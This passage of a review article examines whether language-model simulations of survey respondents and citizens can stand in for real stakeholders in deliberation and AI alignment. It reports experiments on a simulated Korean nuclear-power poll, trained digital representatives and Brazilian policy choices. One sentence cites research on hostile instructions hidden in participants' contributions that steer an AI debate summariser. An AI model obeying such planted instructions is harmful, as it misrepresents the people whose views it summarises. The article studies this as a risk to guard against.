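To find out whether the discussion caused the changes, Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with each simulated respondent able to see only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, these groups ended with almost the same average split as the original groups, within half a person per group. Other participants had some influence. Individual groups' splits differed between the two conditions by 0.32 people more than they did between reruns of the same condition, mostly on the one question that had divided the personas from the start. But reminding the simulated respondents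 of their starting position reduced the changes far more than hiding the other speakers did.

Judging the transcripts would not have revealed this. Two other models rated the discussions and scored groups in which nobody changed sides at least as high on nearly every measure as groups in which someone did.

### Comparison with a real deliberative poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Its organisers surveyed a panel before it received any information, after it studied the arguments, and after a three-day meeting. Jang and colleagues simulated the process with 498 respondents per model, each based on the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real person in the first survey. The simulated respondents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then held discussions in groups of six. The table shows support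 for resuming construction among those who took a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After statements made alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |
| Range of all six models | 29–89% | 34–63% | 31–49% | 28–49% |

The real panel favoured resuming construction, but every simulated panel ended with a majority for stopping. The closest simulated panel missed the final result by ten percentage points, while a forecast of no change in opinion would have missed by about two.

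All six models correctly gave the panel's recommendation when asked directly, so missing information about the outcome doesn't explain the failure. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one brought no model more than two points closer.

A further experiment suggests why discussion had so little effect. Each simulated respondent read the same argument against its position, but the stated source varied. With every model, fewer respondents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. When the prompt presented the argument as the respondent's own earlier statement, 81–93% changed sides. The simulated respondents apparently followed whatever they were told they had said before.

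The comparison is limited because the simulation left out the real meeting's expert presentations and moderators. The persona prompts also contained only five facts, none of them about energy. The organisers didn't release individual answers from the later surveys, so many people could have changed their minds in both directions while the total stayed at 59%. These limits don't explain why respondents who couldn't hear one another produced nearly the same results as those who could.

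### When the real person supplies more

Results are better when the simulation starts from what a particular person has said about the question itself. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement the group might agree on, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write each participant's criticism from that person's opinion and the draft.

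They argue that a representative doesn't need to reproduce a person's words. It only needs to lead to a result that is equally good for that person. For each participant they therefore compared

estimated approval of the statement based on real criticisms − estimated approval of the statement based on simulated ones.

The trained models caused little or no loss in the quality of the statements, even when they replaced everyone in the group. Untrained models led to clearly worse statements. The participants and questions in the test were not in the training data.

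In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's output expressed the same concern. This was probably easier because the participant had already written an opinion on the question, whereas models that simulate surveys usually have to predict that opinion.

The measure also can't detect omissions that don't affect the outcome of the process. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tends to disregard criticisms that differ greatly from the others. A representative that left out such a criticism would then score no worse, because the real criticism would have had no effect either. Another model estimated approval, and no participant confirmed that a simulated criticism represented them.

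Augmented democracy would give each citizen a software assistant that predicts their views on many policies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes a 2024 test that used models from that period. During Brazil's 2022 election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors fine-tuned models on data from half of the volunteers and predicted the other half's choices from demographic facts, including political orientation.

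The best model, Llama 2 7B, predicted 76.7% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than a rule that assumes left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's. They also predicted 65–77% of the choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict.

This is weaker evidence about individuals than it seems, because some proposals are popular with almost everyone, and always choosing the more popular proposal in each pair might also score well. The models were also less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education, so a system that relied on them would represent some citizens better than others.

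The benefit for averages was clearer. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding simulated choices for another fifth of the volunteers raised this to about 75%. The gain was much smaller with a larger starting sample, as one would expect from a model that provides only as much information as a limited number of respondents.

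### Prediction is not participation

Even a perfectly accurate simulation would be open to an objection about legitimacy. If a model could predict every vote in an election, most people would still want to hold the election. Voters express a preference and also exercise authority over the result, and replacing their votes with simulated ones would give that authority to whoever runs the simulation.

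Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about values may still accept principles that come from a fair process. They also distinguish inclusion from participation. A language model includes millions of people in the sense that it trained on their writing, but they had no say in what it became. Simulating their answers doesn't give them one. By contrast, the participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* knew what their votes were for and could propose rules the researchers hadn't thought of.

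Real processes also exclude almost everyone. Only 1,002 US adults took part in that project, and the rest had no say in it. But the participants could object, change their minds or notice that a question was badly framed, and the rules would affect them. A simulation can't show that someone has changed their mind since the model's training data ended.

In a second reply, Neuman argues that alignment shouldn't follow preferences at all, because majorities can support discrimination and people can be misinformed. He sees alignment as a question of justified governance. He suggests that a model without a social position of its own might offer a "view from everywhere" that combines many standpoints. Such a model could be a useful adviser on what is fair, but that doesn't make it a representative. Neuman also warns that a calm, inclusive tone may reflect only what post-training rewards.

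The objection is weaker when citizens choose to use an assistant, can inspect its predictions and can overrule them, because the assistant then extends their participation, much as a proxy vote does. Such an assistant needs to be protected from manipulation as well as accurate. Another part of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis is about how hostile instructions hidden in participants' contributions can steer an AI system that summarises a debate.

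Those who ran the most relevant experiments accept the objection. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for testing decision procedures, not for replacing people who are accountable for decisions. Jang and colleagues say their results are a reason not to let simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

### Matching the use to the evidence

Whether simulated stakeholders are good enough depends on which features of a population the work needs.

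| Use | What the simulation must get right | What people still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments and piloting a method | A wide range of plausible positions, in any proportions | Add what is missing and repeat the final test |
| Estimating an average | The average answer to each question | Supply a sample large enough to correct the bias |
| Representing disagreement | How many people hold each view, and which views go together | Supply most of the data |
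| Representing a person | That person's answers to new questions | Authorise the representative, check it and overrule it |

Finding arguments is the least demanding use of simulated stakeholders because it doesn't matter how many respondents make a point. This use is close to what Overton pluralism requires. In the Korean experiments, simulated respondents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave during a discussion, and most gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues regard this as the more promising use, but they had no record of human arguments for comparison, so a whole perspective could be missing without anyone noticing. Piloting is also relatively undemanding. AlpacaFarm ranked training methods well without simulating individuals, and its users could confirm the top-ranked method with human labels.

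Simulated averages can help a team judge which of several rules is likely to be popular, and a modest human sample can correct them. But a method such as group-aware consensus, which lets a minority block a principle, needs realistic disagreement as well as average support. The simulated philosophers and Korean citizens did not disagree realistically. Representing an individual is harder still, since models recovered only about a tenth of the lasting differences in how people answer particular questions.

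A single project can combine these uses. Before the public vote in *Collective Constitutional AI*, the researchers wrote 21 statements to show participants what a suitable principle looked like. Simulated stakeholders could have suggested a wider selection and helped the team find confusing wording. The 1,002 participants would still have cast the votes.
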